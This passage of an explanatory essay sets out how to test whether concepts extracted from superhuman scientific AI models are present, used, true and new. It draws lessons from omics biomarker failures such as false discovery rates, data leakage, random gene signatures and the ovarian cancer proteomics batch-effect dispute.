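# How to Tell Whether Concepts Extracted from Superhuman Scientific Models Are Real

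## What is an extracted concept, and what would make it real?

Interpretability research studies how trained AI models arrive at their outputs. Much of it serves safety or debugging, but a smaller part aims to learn something about nature, a game or a branch of mathematics by examining a model that performs better there than people do. Such a superhuman scientific model is narrow. It might only predict the shape of a protein from its sequence, or only choose chess moves. Its developers choose the data and the training procedure but don't write the rules it learns, so it may contain regularities that nobody has described.

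*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats an AI's superior performance in a scientific field as a sign that it represents something about the world that people do not yet know. The paper describes microscope AI, in which researchers train a network on a data set and then study the network to find out which patterns it contains. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) lists "learning from superhuman models" among the ways interpretability could shape future practice. Its example is the interpretability company Goodfire's work on Evo 2, a large biological model from the Arc Institute.

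In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) drew two overlapping circles. H contains human concepts and the abilities that come with them, and M contains the machine's. They argue that most interpretability research looks only at the overlap, and they wanted to study the part of M outside H, written M−H. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a strong move that surprised both Lee and the commentators. They searched AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for concepts in M−H and taught some of them to four grandmasters.

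A model can outperform experts without containing any concept that is new to them. Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They are interested only in the last two. For example, a model could outperform a tired doctor by weighing forty familiar signs more consistently, even if it contained only textbook knowledge.

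They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps to solve a task, with everything irrelevant removed. In chess, usefulness is close to truth because the rules of the game define the whole domain. In medicine, a useful concept can be false, since a pattern may help a model score well on a hospital's records without being true of the disease.

### How researchers read a model

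A hypothetical model takes a photograph of a wheat leaf that still looks healthy and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that a fungal disease will break out on the plant within ten days. It outperforms experienced agronomists on 10,000 photographs.

The model passes the photograph through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, say 500 of them, called activations. Nobody assigned these numbers a meaning, and reading them one at a time seldom helps, because a single unit in a network tends to respond to several unrelated things.

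A researcher uses a probe to look for a property she chose in advance. Suppose she suspects that leaf age matters. A botanist labels the leaves in 2,000 photographs as young or old, and the researcher trains a small classifier whose only input is the 500 activations. If the classifier then sorts new photographs correctly, the activations carry information about age. Probes are of limited use for discovery because they find only properties that somebody thought to look for.

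With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the researcher doesn't have to make such a guess. An SAE is a second network that represents the 500 activations using a few active units from a large dictionary, perhaps 20 out of 4,000, and then reconstructs the activations from those few. Each unit in the dictionary is a feature, and the features start out unlabeled. To label feature 212, the researcher looks at the fifty photographs on which it is most active, sees a pale stripe beside the leaf's central vein in most of them, and names the feature "pale stripe". That label is only a hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that the same procedure often yields a plausible explanation even for an arbitrary direction in the activations.

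Attribution estimates how much each part of the model contributed to a particular output. For one photograph with a risk score of 0.8, it might credit 0.3 to feature 212. Many attribution methods compute how much a tiny change in the feature would change the score and extrapolate from there, sometimes poorly.

Ablation measures a feature's effect by experiment instead of estimating it. The researcher sets feature 212 to zero, runs all the photographs again and compares the forecasts. If accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent, while zeroing other features of similar strength barely lowers it, the model depends on whatever feature 212 carries. She still has to be careful, because removing part of a network puts it in a state that never came up in training, and it may behave oddly for that reason alone.

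Distillation reproduces a model's behaviour in a simpler form. Engineers often use the word for any smaller copy of a network, but the kind that matters to a scientist is a copy that people can read. The researcher might find that one rule matches the leaf model's forecast on 93 percent of photographs: if the stripe is wider than one millimetre and the leaf is younger than three weeks, expect disease. She could use that rule in a field, but so far she has checked it only against the model's forecasts.

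### Four claims in one announcement

Suppose she now announces that a pale stripe beside the central vein is an early sign of the disease. The announcement contains four claims:

1. The concept is **present**: the model's activations carry it.
2. The concept is **used**: the model's output depends on it.
3. The concept is **true of the world**: it describes wheat and the fungus, and would hold for plants outside this collection of photographs.
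4. The concept is **new**: people did not already have it.

Each needs its own evidence, because any of them can hold while the next one fails.

A model's activations can encode a concept that its output doesn't depend on. For example, a probe may read leaf age from the activations almost perfectly although the forecast never uses age. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a successful probe shows a correlation, and that researchers can train one on activations that have no causal connection to the output. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the quality of play.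 This is a reason to doubt that the strongest play depends on the human concepts, but it isn't proof, since the deeper layers might carry the same information in a form that is harder to read out. Removing a concept and checking whether the moves change would be a more direct test.

A model can also use a concept that is false. Suppose most of the wheat plants that fell ill stood in one greenhouse, where the damp air helps the fungus and the lamps cause a glare along the central vein that looks like a pale stripe in photographs. The stripe predicts the disease well, and ablation correctly shows that the model relies on it, but the stripe is neither a cause nor an effect of the fungus. The greenhouse is a confounder, a third factor that is tied to both signal and outcome and creates a misleading association between them. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on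 appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives a human example in which people with high exposure to some substance also smoke more, and smoking causes the disease that a careless analyst would attribute to the substance.

The glare might even explain why the model is superhuman. Agronomists know to ignore it, so a model that uses it outperforms them on these photographs. Sharkey and colleagues cite a similar case, in which image models identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. These models represent the fingers and use them, but the link between fingers and fish comes from how people photograph fish.

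Whether a test can detect the greenhouse glare depends on where the test data come from. Suppose the researcher set aside 1,000 of her 10,000 photographs before training and scored the model on those. Those photographs are a held-out split, data set aside from the same source as the training data. A held-out split catches a model that has merely memorized its training examples, but not one that relies on the glare, because the held-out photographs come from the same greenhouse. To detect the glare, she needs an independent cohort, which is a set of people or samples (here plants) collected separately from those used for discovery. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a report from a US advisory body on tests that combine many molecular measurements, recommends that such samples ideally come from another time, other institutions and a different population,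 and be processed by a different laboratory.

Both kinds of test usually use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes it as the probability that a randomly drawn diseased individual gets a higher value than a randomly drawn healthy one. Suppose three plants that later fell ill scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three that stayed healthy scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sick plant scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a sick and a healthy plant, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two groups, whatever the reason, so the leaf model could reach 0.95 on its held-out split and 0.5 on a farm that photographs its wheat in daylight.

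Extracted concepts are often true but already familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the activations of AlphaZero, which was trained without human games. Nobody learned new chess from those concepts, but the finding shows that a network can arrive at ideas people recognize as sound without learning from human examples. A method that recovers known concepts has passed a reasonable first check.

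A false concept can easily be new. Handbooks of plant disease don't mention the stripe of glare that greenhouse lamps produce, so it would appear new in a literature search. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) distinguishes between interpretability and explainability. Physicists need interpretability to check and trust a result, and they need explainability, which relates the result to prior scientific knowledge, before they can call it a discovery. In practice, checking a result and establishing a discovery can conflict. The easiest way to check an extracted concept is to compare it with what experts already believe, and some benchmarks score explanations this way. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* describes one, FIX, that compares explanations with established concepts in fields such as astrophysics and medicine. A new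 concept would score badly on it even if it were true.

The four claims are in the order in which researchers usually meet them, but truth does not strictly depend on the first two. The researcher might mislabel feature 212, go out to the field with her misreading, and find that pale stripes really do precede the disease. The evidence from the plants would then support her idea, even though the model had led her to it by luck. If presence or use fails, she loses her original reason for expecting the idea to be right.

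### Why reading the model cannot show that a concept is true

Two farms could produce the same 10,000 photographs, with the same outcomes, for different reasons. On one farm, the fungus bleaches a stripe into the leaf, while on the other, lamps cause the stripe and damp air brings the fungus. The same training run on either set would yield the same model, and every probe, SAE, attribution score and ablation on that set would give the same result. So no one can tell from the model's internals which farm it came from. Finding out requires evidence from beyond the model and its training data, for instance from moving the lamps, or from infecting a plant in dry daylight and watching the leaf.

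Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) write in *From Observation to Insight* that interpretability is about interpreting "the model, not the world". In one of their cases, a network trained on planetary orbits predicted the paths accurately, but probing found no Newtonian mechanics inside. In another, the internal patterns of single-cell models reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. This second failure is only partial, because joint activity is a real property of cells. A concept built on it can be true as a statement of association but false as a statement of cause, so anyone who announces a concept has to say which they mean.

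Posner and colleagues conclude from cases like these that researchers cannot simply extract explanatory knowledge after training, and must encourage it during training. Their examples don't fully support this conclusion, since they also report that SAEs applied to protein models recovered well-established concepts such as binding sites. Some of these models do contain true biology, but the extraction looks much the same when a model does not.

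*Foundational values for foundation models* (2026), on medical imaging, is more hopeful. It argues that if a model gives consistent explanations for the same class of patients, these are more likely to reflect the origin of the disease, especially if several independent models agree. Agreement does make it less likely that the concept is a quirk of one training run. How much more it shows depends mostly on whether the models were trained on independent data. Ten leaf models with different designs would still agree about the stripe if they were all trained on the greenhouse photographs. Agreement among ten models trained on wheat from ten farms with different lighting would be much stronger evidence.

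In *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, Mengaldo (2024) proposes that scientists compare the "machine view", meaning the data a model treated as important, with the human view, and investigate where they differ. He explicitly assumes that the model has learned something useful and causal about the phenomenon, which is what is in dispute for a newly extracted concept. He warns that if the model's patterns are spurious, scientists may waste effort trying to explain them.

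### What omics has to offer, and where it differs

This dispute has come up before in medicine. Omics is the measurement of very many biological molecules at once, such as genes, transcripts or proteins, and one of the great hopes for it was that it would supply new biomarkers. The FDA's *The BEST Resource* (2016) defines a biomarker as a characteristic measured as an indicator of normal biology, of disease, or of the response to an exposure or treatment. LDL cholesterol, a sign of heart risk, is a familiar example.

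Few of the new candidates reached patients. *Evolving stratification and biomarker discovery in cancer research* counts 41 proteins in clinical use out of 1,261 candidates, and *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* reports that less than 1 percent of published biomarkers enter practice. These figures do not measure how many candidates were false. In *The failure of protein cancer biomarkers to reach the clinic*, Diamandis (2012) separates false discoveries, which nobody could reproduce, from true discoveries that told doctors too little to change a treatment, and he judges the latter group to be the largest. The false discoveries are the ones that matter for extracted concepts, because a true concept is still knowledge even if it has no use in a clinic.

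The two fields closely resemble each other. The Institute of Medicine noted that omics studies often take many more measurements per sample than they have samples, which makes it easy to build a model that fits the discovery data and fails on any other. Researchers using an SAE face the same problem. Sharkey and colleagues mention a dictionary of 16 million units for the language model GPT-4, and even the 4,000 features in the leaf example would outnumber the patients in a study of several hundred. The Institute also observed that a test based on one molecule usually has an evident rationale, because the molecule plays an understood part in the disease, while a test built from many measurements frequently has none. An SAE feature also has no rationale, only a label that somebody wrote after looking at examples. The Institute listed the high degree of hope placed in omics as another thing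 that set its tests apart, and there is similar enthusiasm now for learning from superhuman models.

The comparison with omics is weakest for questions about the model itself. Sharkey and colleagues stress that AI systems allow a degree of access and control that biology does not. A researcher can run the leaf model a million times, zero any feature, retrain from a different random start and repeat the extraction by the next morning. Researchers can therefore test by direct experiment whether a concept is present or used in the model, and can hold those claims to a higher standard than was possible in omics. Testing whether the concept is true of a disease still requires patients, who are as scarce and varied as they were for omics researchers. Chess and mathematics avoid this problem, because a game or a proof can be checked without sampling a population.

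Extracted concepts are initially harder for other laboratories to check than omics candidates were. A candidate protein has a name, and a second laboratory can measure it with its own instruments, but Feature 212 exists only in one SAE trained on one model. Another laboratory can't look for it on a plant until somebody translates it into a measurement, such as the width in millimetres of a stripe on a leaf in daylight.

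## How do thousands of candidates produce a convincing signal by chance?

Even a candidate that any laboratory can measure may have reached the shortlist by luck, and luck matters more as the number of candidates grows. Omics researchers faced this problem in the early 2000s with the microarray, a chip that measures how active thousands of genes are in a single tissue sample.

Suppose a laboratory compares the blood of patients with that of healthy people on 20,000 molecules, of which 20 really differ between the groups. For each molecule, it calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the molecule had no connection with the disease. It accepts every molecule with a p-value below 0.01. The study is large enough to detect a real difference 80 percent of the time, so it finds about 16 of the 20 molecules that really differ. But about 200 of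 the other 19,980, or 1 percent, also have p-values below 0.01 by chance. This gives about 216 findings, 93 percent of which are false.

The chance that a finding is false depends on how many true effects there were to find as well as on the p-value, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean a 1 percent chance that the finding is false. If 2,000 of the 20,000 molecules had differed, the same threshold would have yielded 1,600 true findings and 180 false ones, so only about a tenth of the list would be wrong. Someone searching for unknown biology doesn't know in advance how many molecules differ.

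### Controlling the share of false findings

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all those a study accepts. A laboratory could lower it by tightening the threshold for every molecule. Dividing 0.05 by 20,000 gives 0.0000025, at which even one false finding is unlikely, but many of the real molecules would fail too. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less drastic because it adapts the threshold to the data:

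1. Choose the share of false findings you can tolerate, say 5 percent.
2. Sort all *n* p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Give the p-value at rank *i* its own limit, 0.05 × *i*/*n*.
4. Find the last rank at which the p-value is no larger than its limit.
5. Accept that candidate and everything ranked above it.

With ten candidates, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and so on. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.017, 0.019 and 0.041, and the other five are all above 0.05. The fourth is the last one within its limit, since 0.019 is below 0.020, so the procedure accepts the first four candidates. That includes the third, even though 0.017 exceeds its limit of 0.015. A plain threshold of 0.05 would have accepted the fifth as well.

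The limits come from estimating what share of the accepted candidates are false. If a laboratory tests *n* candidates and accepts all those with p-values up to *p*, chance alone produces at most about *n* × *p* false findings. If it has accepted *i* candidates, the false share is roughly *n* × *p*/*i*, which stays below 5 percent when *p* is below 0.05 × *i*/*n*.

In the blood study, accepting 16 molecules would require p-values of about 0.00004 or less, a threshold 250 times stricter than 0.01. At that threshold, a study of the same size would miss many of the real molecules, so the laboratory needs more patients. *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer* (Michiels, Koscielny and Hill, 2007) cites a calculation for 20,000 genes, 200 of which truly differ twofold between two groups of patients. With five patients per group, 182 of the 200 top-ranked genes would be false positives. Reducing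 the share of false positives to 5 percent would take 56 patients per group.

The procedure's guarantee holds on average and under certain assumptions, and it covers only the tests the researcher counts. Michiels and colleagues point out that some software runs several prediction methods on the same data, which makes it tempting to publish only the best result. Interpretability researchers face the same temptation. A researcher who checks 4,000 features in each of 12 layers against three different outcomes has run 144,000 tests, even if her article describes only one. At a threshold of 0.01, she could expect about 1,440 hits from noise.

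### Overfitting, leakage and inflated effects

Omics researchers often look for a signature, a set of genes whose joint activity is supposed to predict an outcome such as whether a cancer will return. Combining genes makes the problem worse. If some of ten patients relapsed, and 2,000 genes are each on or off at random in each patient, a given gene has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the pattern of relapses exactly, so about two of the 2,000 will match. If the researcher may also add genes together with any weights she chooses, ten genes are generally enough to reproduce any pattern in ten patients, just as a straight line can pass through any two points.

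A model that fits the accidents of its own data in this way is overfitted. In an extreme case, reported in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013) used a computer to tune signatures on one group of patients. They obtained hazard ratios above 20, meaning that patients classed as high-risk had bad outcomes at more than 20 times the rate of the others. The same signatures were useless in other cohorts. Overfitting remains a risk with newer methods. *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery* (Ng, Masarone and colleagues, 2023) warns that machine learning is good at finding answers in large data sets but tends to overfit them.

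The usual defence is cross-validation. The researcher divides the patients into, say, ten parts, builds the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. Sung, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Molecular signatures from omics data*, describe a subtle mistake that can invalidate it. In their example, a researcher uses all the samples to pick the 10 percent of measurements that differ most between cases and controls, and only then divides the data. Each test part has already helped to choose the measurements, so information about the answers has leaked into the model. Sung and colleagues note that this can produce perfect scores even if the "case" and "control" labels are random. To avoid it, the researcher has to repeat the selection within each round, using only that round's training samples. Simon (2006) remarked that biomedical scientists,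 statisticians and computer scientists all frequently overlook this.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured how much leakage lowers the apparent error. One of their data sets had 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes. A rule based on three genes appeared to misclassify only 6.5 percent of the samples, but the error was about 15 percent when the cross-validation included the gene selection. For 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129 genes, the same change raised the error from zero to about 5 percent. Both rules still worked, so leakage had exaggerated a real signal.

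The wheat researcher from the earlier example would make the same mistake if she picked feature 212 because it predicts disease best across all 10,000 photographs, and then set 1,000 of them aside to test it. Those 1,000 photographs would already have influenced her choice.

Selection also inflates real effects. *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005) estimated that in a sample of 77 patients, a gene's measured correlation with the outcome varies by about 0.1 by chance, while the genes that stood out had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose 1,000 genes all have a true correlation of 0.3, with independent chance errors of about 0.1. The luckiest gene will have a measured correlation of about 0.6 and top the ranking. If the laboratory publishes 0.6 as the true correlation, its only mistake is to trust the size of an effect it selected for being large,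 and the next study will find something near 0.3.

This kind of overoptimism was widespread in early cancer work. *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays* (Michiels, Koscielny and Hill, 2005) reanalysed seven published studies. The original teams had split their patients into training and test groups only once, and the reanalysis repeated the split many times. According to Bischoff's summary in *Funktionelle Genomik und Tumorprognose* (2005), classification was very unreliable in five of the studies, and the published results of all seven were too optimistic.

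### The random signatures that predicted breast cancer survival

Larger samples and cleaner cross-validation would have prevented many of these errors, but not the one reported in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011).

Hundreds of cancer studies had made the same kind of argument. A team studied a mechanism in animals or cultured cells, derived a set of genes whose activity changed with it, and showed that this set predicted the outcome for human patients. The team then concluded that the mechanism mattered in human cancer. Venet and colleagues tested whether three gene sets with no apparent connection to cancer could also predict patients' outcomes. One set reflected the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, another reflected the position of skin cells on the body, and the third came from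 the brains of mice that had suffered "social defeat" by other mice. All three significantly predicted survival among 295 breast cancer patients from the Netherlands Cancer Institute.

They then collected 47 published breast cancer signatures. For each one, they drew 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. They reduced every set, published or random, to a single score per patient that captured as much of the variation in those genes as one number can. They then split the patients at the median score and measured how strongly survival differed between the two halves.

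Of the 47 published signatures, 42 were significantly associated with survival. But 11 did worse than the median random gene set of the same size, and only 18 did better than 95 percent of random sets. Larger random sets were more likely to be significant. More than 90 percent of those with over 100 genes were, and so were all 1,000 random sets matched in size to each of the two largest signatures, which had 714 and 1,345 genes.

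A false discovery correction does not help much with this. Venet and colleagues found that 26 percent of individual genes predicted survival at a threshold of 0.05, compared with the 5 percent expected from noise alone, and 17 percent of all genes still predicted it after correction. Most of those associations were real. The mistake was to assume that a gene set with no role in cancer would show no association with survival. If most sets show one, finding another is almost no evidence about the mechanism behind it, even at a p-value of 0.00001. About 30 percent of the random sets in a broader comparison also reached that level.

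Most of the shared signal came from proliferation, the rate at which cells divide. Fast-dividing tumours tend to be more dangerous, and doctors had used this as a prognostic sign for decades. Cell division also changes the activity of thousands of genes, so a random handful of genes will usually include some that follow it. To measure proliferation, Venet and colleagues started from PCNA, a protein involved in copying DNA. They took the 131 genes whose activity rose and fell most closely with it in 36 normal tissues, and used the median activity of those genes in each tumour as its proliferation index.

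Adjusting the data for this index removed most of the published signatures' power to predict survival, though a few remained strong. The adjustment itself might have damaged the data, but the associations survived when the adjustment was repeated with the index values shuffled among patients. Signatures that followed the index more closely also predicted survival better, with a correlation of about 0.9.

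Some teams had removed the known cell-division genes from their signatures, but this was not enough, because 58 percent of all genes on the chip correlated with the index. Venet and colleagues treat proliferation as a confounder, like the greenhouse in the wheat example. They stress that they had not shown that proliferation drives breast cancer, and that a signature can be useful in a clinic without revealing a mechanism.

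### Objections to the random comparison

Liu and colleagues, who had developed a signature of their own, raised two objections. High activity in a biological signature should predict either a worse outcome or a better one, depending on the signature, but Venet and colleagues had counted results in both directions as successes. Liu and colleagues estimated that specifying the direction in advance would halve the number of random successes, and halve it again for signatures that contain both genes that should go up and genes that should go down.

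This correction is fair, but it changes the result only for borderline signatures. In the broader comparison, 77 percent of random sets predicted survival at the 0.05 threshold. Halving that twice leaves about 19 percent, still far more than noise would produce. If a published signature did worse than the median, at least 500 of the 1,000 random sets did better. If three quarters of those were excluded for pointing the wrong way, about 125 would remain, while the 5 percent standard allows 50.

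Liu and colleagues also objected that Venet and colleagues had tested the laughter, skin and mouse signatures in only one cohort. A signature that succeeds there by luck should fail elsewhere, so Liu and colleagues tested the mouse signature again. Its hazard ratio was 2.4 in the original cohort but roughly 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1 in the new analyses, where 1 means no difference. However, the new patients all had HER2-positive cancer, in which tumours carry too much of a particular growth receptor. Venet and colleagues had noted that proliferation is informative mostly in a different group, tumours with oestrogen receptors. The mouse signature may therefore have failed because the patients were different, not because it had first succeeded by luck.

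Venet and colleagues also repeated their main comparison in a second cohort of nearly 400 patients. There, between 29 and 31 percent of the published signatures beat the best 5 percent of random sets, fewer than in the first cohort, and the ranking of the signatures hardly changed. So an independent cohort exposes overfitted signatures, such as those with hazard ratios above 20, but a signature that merely tracks proliferation can still pass, because proliferation also predicts survival in the new patients.

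Despite their criticism, Liu and colleagues adopted the comparison with 1,000 random sets as one of their own guidelines. Their 17-gene signature ranked 2nd, 12th and 2nd in three such comparisons. They had a stake in that result, but it suggests that the standard can be met.

In a later reply, *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer*, Saberi Ansar, Eslahchii and colleagues (2019) shuffled the patients' outcomes 1,000 times and found that 40 of 48 published signatures did better with the true outcomes than with the shuffled ones. Shuffling outcomes and choosing random genes both provide a null baseline, the result the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. But shuffling the outcomes breaks every link between genes and survival, including the link through proliferation. A signature that beats shuffled outcomes therefore has some association with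 survival, which Venet and colleagues had already confirmed for most of them. Only the comparison with random genes tests whether the choice of genes mattered.

### Why the gene lists kept changing

If many sets of genes carry the same signal, a small change in the data should change which set ranks highest. This happened with a well-known 70-gene signature for breast cancer. Michiels and colleagues reanalyzed data from the 97 patients used to derive it. They drew 78 of the patients at random 500 times, and each time listed the 50 genes most correlated with the outcome. Only 14 of the 70 published genes appeared in more than half of the lists, while 564 different genes appeared at least once.

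Ein-Dor and colleagues ran a similar test on 96 of the patients. Any two random groups of 77 shared at least 58 patients, but their top-70 gene lists had only 33.7 genes in common on average. When the team used a resampling method that better imitates drawing new patients, the overlap fell to 12.2 genes. They also built predictors from genes further down the ranking and found seven other sets of 70 that predicted as well as the top set, including the genes ranked 701 to 770.

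More patients would stabilize the gene lists, but Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that two breast cancer studies would each need several thousand patients for their lists to overlap by half. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled 1,372 samples from eight data sets and found an average overlap of only 16.56 percent between signatures built from 600 samples each. Yet signatures built from just 300 samples agreed on up to 94.61 percent of their predictions.

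So a signal can be real even if the list of genes is unstable. The 70-gene signature later passed tests in independent patients and became an approved diagnostic product. But the instability undermines the claim that these particular genes are special, and any theory of the disease based on them. A stable list doesn't prove much either. *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability* describes two selection methods that were more stable than random choice but less accurate. They kept choosing genes with low activity and a few extreme values, almost regardless of which patients were ill.

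### Random features as the comparison for a dictionary

An SAE dictionary resembles a microarray in that its features can carry overlapping information. Suppose infected wheat leaves become slightly paler all over, too little for an agronomist to notice. Of the 4,000 features in the leaf model's dictionary, 1,500 might respond to paleness to some degree, including features for leaf edges, shadows and soil. All of them would then predict disease, many with tiny p-values. Feature 212, the "pale stripe", might be one of the 1,500, so its p-value against zero could not show that stripes have anything to do with the fungus.

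The researcher could instead draw 1,000 other features from the same dictionary, matched for how often they are active, and count how many predict disease as well as feature 212 does. If she is testing a group of ten features, the random groups should also have ten. She needs new photographs for this, because she chose feature 212 for its performance on the old ones, where it would beat random features even if its success were due to chance. If she has no new photographs, she can shuffle the disease labels and rerun the whole search many times to see how well the best of 4,000 features predicts the labels by chance. Shuffling accounts for the search, but as with the breast cancer signatures, she still won't know whether the stripe predicts disease any better than general paleness does.

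She can test that by comparing leaves that are equally pale overall. If the stripe still predicts disease among them, it carries information that paleness doesn't. If not, her evidence supports the less interesting claim that infected leaves lose a little colour. That may well be true, and even new to agronomists, but it is a different concept from the one on the label. A second team that trains its own dictionary might find a feature for leaf edges whose forecasts agree almost perfectly with hers. As with Kim's signatures, the agreement would be evidence for a signal that both features share, but it wouldn't favour either team's name for it.

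## How can a repeatable signal come from the wrong cause?

Suppose a study recruits 200 people from two clinics. Clinic A takes referrals, and 80 of its 100 people are sick. Clinic B does routine check-ups, and 20 of its 100 are sick. The laboratory measures several hundred substances in everyone's blood samples. One of them is a trace of plastic that comes from the tubes used at clinic A, not from anyone's body. The plastic value is 1 for everyone from A and 0 for everyone from B.

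The study contains 10,000 pairs of one sick and one healthy person. In 6,400 of them, the sick person comes from A and the healthy one from B, so the plastic ranks them correctly. In 400 pairs, the clinics are reversed and the ranking is wrong. In the remaining 3,200, both people come from the same clinic and have the same value, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (6,400 + 1,600)/10,000, or 0.8.

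An association this strong would arise by chance less than once in a quadrillion studies, so it would remain significant after any correction for the number of substances tested. If the researcher holds out a random fifth of the people, the plastic's AUROC will be about 0.8 on them too, because they come from the same two clinics in about the same proportions. Recruiting another 10,000 people from these clinics would only make the estimate more precise. But within each clinic, everyone has the same value, so the AUROC is 0.5.

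The clinic is a confounder, and it misleads only because it is associated with both the plastic and the disease. If each clinic had 50 sick people, the plastic would score 0.5 overall. The plastic is an example of a batch effect, a difference between samples caused by when, where or how they were processed. In *Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors in clinical trials*, McShane, Cavenagh and colleagues (2013) point out that omics instruments are sensitive enough to detect subtle biology, but this sensitivity also makes some of them respond to how a sample was collected, processed and stored. Whether the patient had fasted can also affect the results.

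### The ovarian cancer blood test

In February 2002, Emanuel Petricoin, Lance Liotta and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that they could detect ovarian cancer from a pattern of proteins in the blood. They developed the test on 50 women with cancer and 50 without, then tried it on other samples. *Serum diagnosis of diffuse large B-cell lymphomas* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2007) gives the test's sensitivity as 100 percent and its specificity as 95 percent, meaning that it detected every cancer and gave a false positive for one in twenty women without the disease.

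The test used a form of mass spectrometry. A technician puts serum on a chip that binds some of its proteins, and a laser knocks these off into a detector, which sorts them by mass-to-charge ratio, or m/z. This produces a spectrum, a curve of thousands of points that peaks wherever many particles share a ratio. The published pattern was a handful of positions on this curve, with no explanation of what they measured.

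The team put its spectra online, along with those from two more experiments. For the second data set, it ran the original 216 samples on a different type of chip. For the third, it used that chip on new samples from 162 women with cancer and 91 without. Three biostatisticians at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, Keith Baggerly, Jeffrey Morris and Kevin Coombes, reanalysed all three sets.

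They could not reproduce the results in the first two. In the third, separating the cancers from the controls was suspiciously easy, because two positions, m/z 2.79 and m/z 245.2, were enough to do it perfectly. A singly charged particle with an m/z of 2.79 would be lighter than a helium atom. In this part of the spectrum, the curve mostly reflects electrical noise in the machine, which should not depend on whether a woman has cancer but can easily depend on when her sample was run. Baggerly (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI/MALDI Spectra*, showed a sample of the file names, numbered 382 to 405 for the controls and 430 to 465 for the cancers. The laboratory had apparently processed the two groups separately.

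Petricoin's team objected in a commentary subtitled "Producers and Consumers". The team argued that nobody should interpret values as low as 2.79, because they lay far below the lowest m/z used to calibrate the machine, 1,084. The team also said that technicians had mixed cases and controls at random on every chip, so processing order couldn't explain the difference and the signal had to be real biology among very small molecules. Another research group, using the third data set as a blind test, had found that 18 positions from the second set also separated the third perfectly. In a later article, *Importance of Communication Between Producers and Consumers of Publicly Available Experimental Data*, Liotta, Lowenthal and colleagues (2005) warned that people who reuse public data without consulting its producers may draw inappropriate conclusions.

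Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) answered these points in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*. They agreed that low values are a poor basis for a diagnosis, but the original team had used them too. By Baggerly's count, 8 of the 17 positions in its published patterns were below 1,084. Baggerly and his colleagues had used the noise region as a negative test, to see how well a classifier does where there should be nothing to find. As for the random mixing, the original team had written on its website by December 2004 that the samples in the third set "were not randomized", so that the team could study the effect of automation.

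The apparent replication had another explanation. The third data set was so easy to classify that 18 positions chosen at random also separated the groups almost perfectly. At 13 of the 18 published positions, the difference between cancer patients and healthy women reversed direction from the second data set to the third. A protein that tumours release into the blood should not behave like that. The blind test had shown that the groups differed in both data sets, but not that they differed in the same way.

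The team considered its best evidence to be a newer set of spectra from a higher-resolution machine, for which it had also reported perfect accuracy. But here too, the laboratory had run all the controls before any of the cancer samples, and the machine had broken down partway through. Baggerly told MDedge, a medical news outlet, that this is the worst kind of design for a machine whose calibration can drift. He and his colleagues found that a peak near one of the supposed cancer markers was high in the healthy women and in only half of the cancer patients. They attributed this split to the breakdown, which had mainly affected the later runs. The team replied that it had chosen the order deliberately and had never claimed to randomize that experiment. This answers the suspicion of carelessness, but the order confounds the results just as much when it is planned.

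The blood may still have contained a sign of cancer. Baggerly and colleagues called the situation indeterminate, because either disease or processing could have produced the differences. Their evidence is stronger for the later experiments than for the original *Lancet* data. For the *Lancet* data, they showed that the original team had not randomized the subgroup of women with benign disease, and they could not reproduce the team's result. They blamed the design of the experiments rather than the technology.

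### Microbes in tumours

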